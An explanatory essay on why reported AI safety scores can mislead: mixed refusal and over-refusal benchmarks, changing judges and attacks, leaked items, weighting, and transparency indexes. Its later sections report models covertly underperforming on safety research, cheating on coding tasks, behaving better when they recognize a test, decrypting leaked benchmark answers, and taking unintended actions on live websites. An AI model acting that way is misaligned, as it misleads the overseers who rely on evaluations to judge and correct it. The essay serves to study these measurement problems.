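In each year, the model that refused more harmful requests also answered fewer harmless ones. But both developers' models improved on both tests over time, because they got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An analyst who saw only the negative correlation within each year might conclude that a model can't improve on one test without getting worse on the other.

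The relationship between refusal and over-refusal tests may be changing. Desai and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.51 between them for models released before October 2024, and −0.30 for later ones. Each group has only about 26 models, so the difference could be chance. If the difference is real, a factor estimated on one generation of models may not mean the same thing for the next. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that future models will need a new calibration.

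### Three kinds of request in HarmBench

Tracking each benchmark separately would avoid some of these problems, but even a single benchmark can measure several traits at once. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HarmBench results for 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. HarmBench has about 200 direct harmful requests, 100 with a longer context, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics.

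Stewart and colleagues fitted models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The prediction error (log-loss) was 0.322 for the best model with a single trait and 0.258 for a model with a separate trait for each kind of request. Without the copyright items, the error fell only from 0.293 with one trait to 0.278 with two. So the copyright items probably account for much of the difference, but not all of it.

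A model can reproduce a song's lyrics only if it memorized them in training, so a developer who removed lyrics from the training data could improve a model's HarmBench score without making it any more likely to refuse a request for help with a cyberattack. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, the number left after removing the copyright items, so their refusal factor probably avoids this problem.

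Mixing traits can also distort comparisons between developers. On 13 items, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability had different chances of passing. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each kind of request, only one item still showed a difference. They caution that this matching can also hide real differences between developers. The comparison also included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

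### Safety tests that track reasoning

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no tests of general capability, so they couldn't measure how much it contributed to each safety score. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, does include such tests. It analyses 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. The researchers didn't label the benchmarks for the program as reasoning or safety, but it found two main dimensions that matched those categories.

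The table gives each benchmark's correlation with the two dimensions. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, and Ai2's safety dimension ran backwards, so the signs in the last column are reversed to make positive mean safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
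| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.89 | −0.21 |

BBQ and WMDP don't belong with the refusal tests. A BBQ question might describe a man and a woman who go to the gym, then ask which of them is strong, although the passage doesn't say. A model may choose the man because it is prejudiced or because it reads carelessly. Consistent with this, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

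A BBQ score can rise or fall as models become more capable, depending on which questions a developer reports. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated capability scores for 26 chat models from a dozen general benchmarks, then correlated these with the models' safety scores. The correlation was 0.77 for the half of BBQ where the passage gives the answer, and −0.37 for the half where it doesn't.

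WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats. When it is used as a safety test, wrong answers count as safer. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly, so they score as less safe. Refusals can also count as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions that Desai and colleagues asked, so low accuracy may reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge.

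Ai2's results are limited because all the models came out by March 2025, and a different set of benchmarks might produce different dimensions. The set included six reasoning benchmarks, so a reasoning dimension was to be expected. But the finding that BBQ, or at least part of it, follows capability is fairly convincing, because three teams reached it using different models and methods.

The truthfulness factor may have the same problem. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between capability and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored written answers instead, so that figure may not apply to their results. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) warns more generally that factors extracted from benchmark scores are often just proxies for model size.

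### More capable, and so "safer"

A composite safety score can therefore rise because models became more capable. Suppose a developer averages two refusal tests and one other test. Its new model reasons better and knows more than the old one, but refuses exactly the same requests:

| Other test in the suite | Two refusal tests | Other test, old model | Other test, new model | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
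| BBQ | 80 and 80 | 60 | 90 | 73 → 83 |
| WMDP | 80 and 80 | 60 | 40 | 73 → 67 |

The same new model looks much safer if the suite includes BBQ and less safe if it includes WMDP. If the suite includes both, the effects partly cancel and the composite rises from 70 to 72.5.

Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when developers present capability gains as safety progress. A model that stops making biased guesses is still better for its users, whatever the reason, and a model that knows more about pathogens may really be more dangerous. But to know whether developers' safety work is succeeding, you need to separate its effect from the changes that larger models would have brought anyway.

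Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. Evaluators could also subtract the part of a safety score that capability predicts, but this could remove real improvements, because developers who build more capable models may also have better safety teams. It is probably clearer to publish separate scores for the refusal tests, BBQ and WMDP.

### Changing the mix

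A composite doesn't have to measure a single trait to be useful. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn baby's health that needn't rise and fall together. But when the parts can move separately, their weights decide what the total means. Take two models:

| Model | Refusing harm | Answering benign requests | Weighted 3 to 1 | Weighted equally |
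|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 60 | 82.5 | 75 |
| Y | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model X leads model Y by 2.5 points when refusing harm counts three times as much as the other measure, and Y leads by 5 when the two count equally, though neither model has changed. If w is the share of the weight on refusing harm, X scores 60 + 30w and Y scores 80 whatever the weights, so X leads whenever w is more than two thirds.

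A developer can cross that line unintentionally. If a suite has one test of each kind and someone adds two more refusal tests, a simple average now weights refusal 3 to 1, and X's score rises from 75 to 82.5. The weights shift even if the new tests add little information, as SORRY-Bench would to a suite that already had HarmBench.

Rankings of real models can be just as sensitive to the weights. *Tulu 3* (2024), Ai2's report on an earlier family of models, averages its safety benchmarks equally to get the final safety score. One of the small models it compares scored 98.4 on HarmBench and 90.4 on XSTest, and another scored 94.7 and 93.3. On those two tests alone, the first model leads by 94.4 to 94.0 with equal weights. If XSTest counts double, the second leads by 93.8 to 93.1.

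Each test's influence on the average score can also change while the official weights stay the same. A test on which all models score about the same hardly affects differences in the average, whatever its weight. *Olmo 3* (2025) compares a 32-billion-parameter model with its rivals, and the scores range from 64.0 to 99.7 on HarmBench but only from 85.5 to 90.6 on BBQ. Stewart and colleagues report that average pass rates on three of HELM Safety's four harm tests are already 92 to 94%, so further gains on those tests can raise the overall score only slightly.

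HELM's average also includes tests that rank models differently. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compares ten models' HELM results with their rankings on a newly generated safety test. The rank correlation was 0.64 for HarmBench, 0.07 for BBQ and −0.51 for XSTest. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but one would expect a negative correlation if XSTest penalizes models for refusing too much.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show that a composite of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard becomes more consistent when the OR-Bench-Hard scores are reversed. The average correlation among the three benchmarks rises from −0.18 to 0.78, and 25 well-chosen items then reproduce the ranking of models almost perfectly. However, the reversed composite measures strictness, so it would be useful for tracking whether models are becoming stricter, but not whether they are becoming better.

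Government statisticians have a similar problem when they update the basket of goods in a price index, and they can handle it by pricing the old and new baskets in the same period. A developer that changes the mix in its safety score can likewise calculate both versions for the same models that year. If it has published the separate results, outsiders can apply the new weights to the old models themselves. With only the average, they can't tell how much of the next change in the score came from the weights.

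## Changes inside a safety test that keeps its name

A developer that keeps the same mix of tests and the same weights in its safety suite can still publish a misleading trend, because a test can change while keeping its name. This year's judge, prompts or test conditions may differ from last year's. Researchers can measure the effect of most of these changes by running old models on the new version of the test or rescoring their saved answers. This doesn't work for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because newer models recognize tests that older ones don't.

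### A new judge

Suppose a developer replaces its judge in the same year that it releases a new model. It has saved the old model's answers, so both judges can score both sets (higher is safer):

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's answers | 80 | 70 |
| New model's answers | 88 | 78 |

The developer's published score fell from 80 last year to 78 this year. The new answers score 8 points higher whichever judge marks them, but the new judge marks both sets 10 points lower, which gives the published change of −2. Statisticians call this comparison a crossed design because every judge scores every set of answers. It separates change in the AI model from change in the scoring, as rescoring old reports did for the Political Terror Scale.

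The example is easy because the new judge is equally strict with both models. Real judges can differ in other ways. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, cites a study that scored the same attacks with two judges. Here a lower rate is safer:

| | Rule-based judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 24% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 36% |

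Changing the judge adds 40 points to one model's rate and takes 4 off the other's, so no single correction would link the two series. If the two models had been last year's and this year's, one judge would have shown safety getting worse and the other a large improvement. A crossed design reveals this conflict, but people have to read a sample of the answers to resolve it.

A new judge can raise or lower a score, but many faults in judging make models look safer than they are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* also describes an attack that had a 0% success rate on every model when the judge searched for set phrases, but a rate as high as 43% on GPT models with a newer judge. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) lists faults in its own test of encoded requests, six of which made models look safer than they were. Researchers are probably less likely to look for a bug when a test shows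 that no attack worked.

The same paper also found the opposite error. Its yes-or-no judge falsely recorded a successful attack on 61 to 70% of harmless plain-text prompts, in effect detecting whether the model had answered at all.

Two judges can also give the same average while disagreeing about individual answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), verdicts from different judges were only moderately correlated. If two judges each mark 20 of 100 answers unsafe but agree on only 10, their averages could differ for a new model that gives more of the answers only one judge marks unsafe. Developers should therefore repeat the crossed comparison for each new generation of models and compare verdicts answer by answer.

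### Harder prompts and stronger attacks

Stronger attacks usually make models look less safe. To compare models fairly, a developer can run an archived copy of the old model against the new attacks. Its saved answers aren't enough, because they respond only to the old attacks. Suppose the old model resisted 90% of last year's attacks and resists 75% of this year's, while the new model resists 85% of this year's. The published score falls from 90% to 85%, although the new model does 10 percentage points better than the old one against this year's attacks.

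Allowing more attempts also raises the measured success rate. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) identifies as a way to inflate success rates. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of answers as successes, fifty attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success, even if every attack fails.

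Tests that alter prompts need a harmless comparison set too. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmless requests when they are encoded. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* points out that this would be a serious problem if the model refused 10% of the same requests in plain text, but unremarkable if it already refused 95%. Without the plain-text rate, a high refusal rate on encoded attacks could simply mean that the model refuses anything encoded.

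Correcting faulty items can also reorder models. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from ninth to second among eleven models when researchers removed about 8.8% of the questions in GSM8K, a maths benchmark, because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Anyone who corrects a test should recalculate the old models' scores without the faulty items, which requires only those models' saved results for each item.

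Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a way to check that a model running only on a company's servers is still the same, by comparing the service's current answers with answers saved earlier. They collected new answers to 500 items from each of 16 services and correctly identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them.

### Leaked items

Leaks into training data usually raise a score, and rerunning old models doesn't expose them, since the prompts haven't changed and the old models never trained on them. Researchers need fresh prompts of the same difficulty, as in this invented example:

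| | Published prompts | Fresh prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Archived model, trained before publication | 80 | 80 |
| New model | 94 | 86 |

The archived model scores the same on both sets of prompts, so the new model's 8-point advantage on the published prompts probably comes from the leak, and the other 6 points of its gain probably come from real improvement. Without the archived model's scores, harder fresh prompts could also have explained the 8-point gap.

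The hard part is matching new prompts to the old ones in difficulty. Truong and colleagues report that researchers have predicted the difficulty of school reading questions from features of the text, and that the predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with measured difficulty. That leaves about 40% of the variation unexplained, and the method is untested on open-ended tasks. Their roadmap also excludes safety evaluation, where the right response depends on context and values. For safety tests, it is probably better to write more new prompts than needed, try them on several archived models and keep those that match the old prompts in difficulty.

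A model can also find leaked answers during the test. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the test and decrypted its answers. BrowseComp is a capability benchmark, but a safety test with web access could have the same problem.

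When developers build a test after training a model, the test items can't have leaked into the training data, though the developers may have trained the model on the behaviour the test measures. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. Readers need this information to judge how well a good score predicts the model's behaviour in new situations.

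### Changed test conditions

In October 2026 Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. This could change scores in several ways at once. Without web search, a model will do worse at finding information and can no longer look up leaked answers. It will also look safer on any measure of unauthorized actions on real websites, because it can't reach those sites.

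Suppose an old model took unauthorized actions in 6% of runs with live access, and a new model does so in 2% of runs without it. If the old model's rate without access is also 2%, the apparent improvement comes entirely from the change in test conditions. Anthropic can check this by rerunning the old model offline and comparing the rate with its stored results, so it doesn't need to restore live access.

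The rerun gives the right correction only if losing access affects both models equally. The effects may differ if Anthropic replaces real websites with simulated ones and the newer model is better at recognizing the simulation.

### Random variation between runs

Before explaining a change, it's worth checking that there is one. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so its score varies from run to run. The reliable-change index, which comes from clinical psychology, divides a difference by its standard error:

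RCI = (new score − old score) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Researchers usually call a change reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Suppose a model's average over several runs rises from 80 to 84, and each average has a standard error of 1.5 points. The index is 4 / 2.12 ≈ 1.9, just short of reliable. With four times as many runs, the standard errors would halve and the index would be about 3.8.

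Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to individual items. Two versions each of Llama and Qwen answered each of 2,000 knowledge questions ten times. From Llama 3 to 3.1, the average rose by 1.6 points, but by the index 11.0% of the items improved and 10.3% got worse. So a small change in the average can hide larger changes in both directions among individual items.

Cacioli also compared single runs of the two Llama versions with this result. The single runs missed 42% of the items that the index counted as changed, and 25% of the changes they did flag weren't reliable. (The abstract calls the second figure 25% of unchanged items, but the counts in the paper show that it is 25% of flagged ones.)

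The item-level results probably overstate how many items changed, because Cacioli used one standard error for all items. For Llama, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If a model has a steady 50% chance on an item, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli also checked the results by shuffling the version labels, and Llama still had more improved items than chance would produce (321, against a 95th percentile of 229). But many of the individual items counted as changed may not have changed.

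Standard errors also assume that the runs are independent. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI found that models in training had used an internal system to read notes from other runs and improve their own answers. If runs share information during a test, a hundred runs provide less evidence than the formula assumes. Even a reliable change may come from the judge, since the index accounts only for chance.

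### When newer models recognize the test

Newer models may recognise a safety test that older models did not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that more capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

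Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness in the model's internal states as well as in what it writes. An investigator examines those states, and a judge rates whether treating the situation as a test influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the system card hardly estimates how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

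This matters for trends because awareness can change how an item works for new models only. Here is an invented example in which neither model is safer than the other in ordinary use:

| | Safe responses in the test | Safe responses in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, which doesn't recognize the test | 73% | 73% |
| New model, which does | 88% | 73% |

The item's threshold is one unit lower for the new model and unchanged for the old one, so the test lacks measurement invariance between the two. If researchers rerun the old model to check the test, it scores 73% again, and they will mistakenly conclude that the test hasn't changed and that the new model is one unit safer on the latent trait. A crossed design for judges wouldn't reveal the problem either, nor would fresh prompts that were equally easy to recognize.

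An experiment in November 2026 produced a pattern much like this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a programming task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Share of runs with cheating | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
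| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated 23 points less often than Fable 5.1 without the line and 46 points less often with it, so that one sentence doubles the apparent progress. If a developer had added the line between the two releases and used Fable 5.1 to correct for its effect, the correction would have been 4 points, but the line lowered Fable 5.2's rate by 27.

The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on one very artificial task. The 23-point improvement also may not match the true improvement, since Fable 5.2 could have recognized the task without the line. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws.

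### Which way awareness moves the score

Several studies support the idea that awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work linking models' remarks about being in a test to more refusals and inflated safety scores. But OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84% of test runs and 5 to 24% of real cases.

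The models' scores depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the task, they succeeded in 22.8%, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions. In a separate experiment, telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right objective and telling them a wrong one moved their scores in opposite directions.

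A safety trend could therefore come from better guessing. If a model guesses right in half of its runs, those success rates average 42%. If the next model guesses right in 80% of its runs, the average rises to 54%, even if it behaves the same way after each kind of guess. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, so the size of the gap is uncertain. OpenAI also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, which suggests the test is more useful for ranking models than for estimating how often they misbehave.

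*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found much smaller effects on refusals. The researchers took reasoning in which a model had remarked that it was in a safety test, and let the model continue either with or without that remark. Across all continuations, the model refused 74.6% of the time with the remark and 73.5% without it. But the model returned to the idea that it was being tested in 69% of the continuations without the remark, so the one-point difference is probably a poor estimate of how much full awareness affects refusals.

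### What an improving score is worth

These results make it hard to interpret some of the improvements developers report. In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that in a difficult test run without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs and Astra in none. The critical post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs of OpenAI's honeypot test, which tempts a model with a forbidden shortcut, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

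Astra didn't take the shortcut in the other runs either, which is some evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole improvement. However, a model can recognize a test without writing that it has. According to Transformer, the evaluation group Apollo concluded from its own tests that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra was more aware of being tested.

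The same difficulty affects other recent releases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but also remarked significantly more often that it was being tested. According to the system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of awareness that it was being tested. If that awareness raised its scores, its alignment could have declined even though the scores stayed flat.

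Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing one internal representation of being tested moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above Opus 4.5's ordinary rate but stayed below Sonnet 4.5's, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. A fair comparison between generations would require the same intervention on the older models, because it might raise their rates too.

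The intervention may also do more than remove awareness. Anthropic found that random changes to the model's internal states had much smaller effects, but a replication described by gentic.news found that control changes could affect behaviour just as much. Until researchers resolve this discrepancy, the increase in misbehaviour can't be used as a numerical correction.

Another approach, used by OpenAI, is to have different models continue the same fixed set of real past conversations from the same point. This removes many of the cues that give a test away, but another model has to simulate any tool responses, and inconsistencies in them can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI therefore has to keep making its simulations more realistic, which changes the test again. It can measure the effect of that change by running old models on both versions, but this won't stop newer models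 from recognizing that they are being tested.

Subtracting an "awareness score" from a safety score wouldn't work either. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several measures of awareness across open models and found that only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. A model that is good at identifying tests may not be the one whose behaviour changes most when it identifies one.

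### Audits of answer patterns

Some distortions leave traces in which items a model passes. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a pattern of answers is, given the model's overall ability. Take four items with a discrimination of 1 and two models that each pass two of them, which puts both at θ = 0:

| Item's threshold | Chance of passing | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | Pass | Fail |
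| −1 | 73% | Pass | Fail |
| 1 | 27% | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | 12% | Fail | Pass |

Models A and B have the same score, but A's pattern has a 41% chance of occurring and B's about 0.1%. A person who failed the easy questions and passed the hard ones might have seen some of the answers in advance. An AI model with such a pattern may recognize some items as part of a test and behave differently on them.

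Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench items. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberately underperforming, but here the instruction made models look safer than they normally are.

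The researchers set the alarm so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It caught 80 to 100% of the runs in which models were extra cautious on only some items, however they worded the instruction. It caught only 35% of the runs in which models were cautious on every item.

Uniform caution is hard to detect because it moves all the items together, as a stricter model normally would. In the experiment, it increased estimated ability by a median of 1.69 units, enough to raise the pass rate on an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. This is the identification problem again, so auditors need an anchor.

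Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a model's results on a new 40-item test with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability, and caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs. Using both methods together caught 94 to 97% of each kind.

This is useful for checking whether a model already in service has changed, but a newly released model has no earlier estimate. Its predecessor's estimate is a poor substitute because developers hope the new model will be safer, and a real improvement of 1.69 units would set off the same alarm. An earlier estimate is also misleading if the model already recognized the test when that estimate was made.

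The method also produces false alarms. If 5 out of 100 models behave differently on some test items, and the method flags 90% of them but also about 10% of the other 95, it will flag four or five models correctly and nine or ten wrongly. Because about two thirds of the flags would be wrong, a flag is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish deception.

The models in this experiment were following an instruction, and a model that had learned to hide its behaviour might be harder to catch. GPT-6 Astra has underperformed without being told to. Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks, described as either safety research or capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden criteria on the safety versions and 16% on the capabilities versions. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, its written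 reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. Researchers saw the gap only when they changed the description of the work and kept the tasks otherwise the same.

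## Changes in what AI developers and safety indexes report

Suppose that six of ten AI developers publish a safety score this year, and their scores average 90. Next year the same six publish unchanged scores, and three more developers publish scores that average 72. The prompts, judges and weights stay the same. The average of the published scores still falls to (6 × 90 + 3 × 72) / 9 = 84, because the three newcomers scored lower than the original six.

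Comparing only the six developers that reported both times, known as a fixed panel, removes the effect of changes in which developers report. But a fixed panel doesn't show how the other four developers are doing. It can also mislead if developers stop reporting when their scores drop, because those that remain will look better than the whole group.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, gives AI companies a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose about their flagship models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to show whether companies become more transparent over time, but also to adjust the indicators as the field changes. These aims conflict, as the results in Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model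 Transparency Index*, make clear:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who prepared the reports | The researchers | The companies | 7 companies, and the researchers for the other 6 |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 kept, 36 adapted, 55 new |

The researchers used the same indicators in 2024 as in 2023, but instead of searching for public information themselves, they asked companies to send reports. Companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise. This was a real gain in transparency, since anyone can now read the information. But companies disclosed it because the researchers asked, so the rise is weaker evidence of what they would disclose unprompted.

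In 2025 only seven companies sent reports, and the researchers covered six others themselves. Based on the published scores, the seven averaged about 54 and the six averaged 25. The average among companies that prepared their own reports therefore fell from 58 to 54, much less than the overall drop from 58 to 41. However, the seven that kept reporting may be the more open companies.

Wan and colleagues provide a partial check on this with six indicators that depend on information that is public by nature, such as openly released model weights, so it shouldn't matter who looks for it. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that sent nothing do seem to be less transparent, but the gap is much narrower than on the full index, so a good part of the overall gap probably comes from who prepared the report.

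The indicators changed too, and some are now harder to satisfy. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) had already suggested higher thresholds, because most developers satisfied many of the indicators. For example, a company used to get a point for clearly describing several of its model's capabilities, even incompletely. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimized late in training. Other indicators became easier. A company that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now get the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know.

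Comparing the two editions on only the nine unchanged indicators would make each worth 11 points out of 100, so a single changed answer would look like a large shift. Those nine may also be unrepresentative, since the researchers had reasons for changing the other 91. Scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators as well would be a better way to link the two editions.

Six companies scored in both editions lost points between 2024 and 2025: Amazon (2), Anthropic (5), Google (6), OpenAI (14), Meta (29) and Mistral (37). A change in who gathered the information can't explain Meta's drop, because Meta prepared its own report both times. It might explain Mistral's, since Mistral sent a report only in 2024. The stricter indicators could have contributed to all six drops.

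The most convincing evidence of a real decline comes from facts that a company stopped disclosing, because that comparison doesn't depend on how an indicator is worded. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

More thorough searching also tends to raise transparency scores, whereas in the human rights information paradox it makes a country look worse. For the six companies without reports, Wan and colleagues added an AI agent, which found information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. Companies could also correct or add to their entries after seeing a first draft of their scores, and the final scores were 9.7 points higher on average.

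### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an index that changes less between editions. Experts grade companies from A to F in six domains, and the institute averages the six grades. The first edition covered six companies and gave its best grade, a C, to Anthropic, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The table compares the scores in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from December, with those in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July:

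| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | – |
| Average | 1.56 | 1.27 | −0.28 |

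The average score of the eight companies in both editions fell from 1.56 to 1.39, and adding Mistral accounts for the other 0.12 of the drop in the overall average. xAI and DeepSeek account for about four fifths of the drop among the eight. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed a grade boundary.

xAI's fall might partly reflect missing information. The institute sends companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and in 2026 xAI didn't return it, for the first time since the first edition. Answering the survey is itself one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, where xAI fell from a C to a D. The survey also has 16 questions on whistleblowing, which belongs to the governance domain, and there xAI fell from a D to an F. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble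 distinguishing poor transparency from poor practice.

The institute kept all 35 indicators from December and added two to the "current harms" domain, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military use. These additions don't seem to explain the drop in the average, because in that domain Anthropic and OpenAI each got a slightly better grade than in December, Google DeepMind stayed at C, and xAI already had an F.

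But outsiders can't work out what the grades would have been without the two new indicators, because reviewers give one grade for a whole domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. One of the seven reviewers was also new in 2026, and might weight the same evidence differently from the others. If the reviewers also graded each indicator separately, anyone could recalculate the scores using only the indicators that appear in both editions.

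### Scores that nobody published

When a score is missing, an analyst can work out the lowest and highest averages that are possible. In the example at the start, the four developers that didn't report in the first year could have scored anything from 0 to 100. The average for all ten was therefore between (540 + 0) / 10 = 54 and (540 + 400) / 10 = 94. The same calculation works for the transparency index if the group of interest is every company that the researchers contacted:

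| | Developers with a score | Average of those | Possible average for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, year 1 | 6 of 10 | 90 | 54 to 94 |
| Example, year 2 | 9 of 10 | 84 | 76 to 86 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 14 of 19 | 58 | 43 to 69 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 13 of 23 | 41 | 23 to 66 |

These ranges require almost no assumptions, but they are wide and overlap, so the true average could have gone up or down in either case.

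These ranges narrow if we assume that companies without a score would do no better, on average, than those with one. The transparency index's average would then be between 43 and 58 in 2024 and between 23 and 41 in 2025, so it must have fallen. The assumption is plausible, because the six companies that sent no report in 2025 but got a score anyway did much worse than the seven that sent one. But companies also stay out for reasons unrelated to how open they are. One told the researchers that it was too busy, and another that it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Even if the average fell, the new indicators could be the cause.

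A more ambitious approach is to model why scores are missing. The simplest models assume that, among developers with similar observable traits, such as size and country, those that report have the same scores on average as those that don't. This assumption, which statisticians call "missing at random", lets an analyst estimate a missing score from the scores of similar developers. It is hard to believe for safety scores, because a developer with a bad result has an obvious reason not to report it.

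A selection model allows for this by making the chance of reporting depend on the score itself:

P(report) = σ(c + dS)

S is the developer's score and σ is again the logistic curve. If d is positive, developers with better scores are more likely to report. Suppose ten of 20 developers would score 90 and the other ten would score 60, so the true average is 75. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second report their scores, the published average is that of nine 90s and three 60s, or 82.5. An analyst who knew those percentages could recover the true average of 75 by counting each published 90 as 1 / 0.9 developers and each published 60 as 1 / 0.3.

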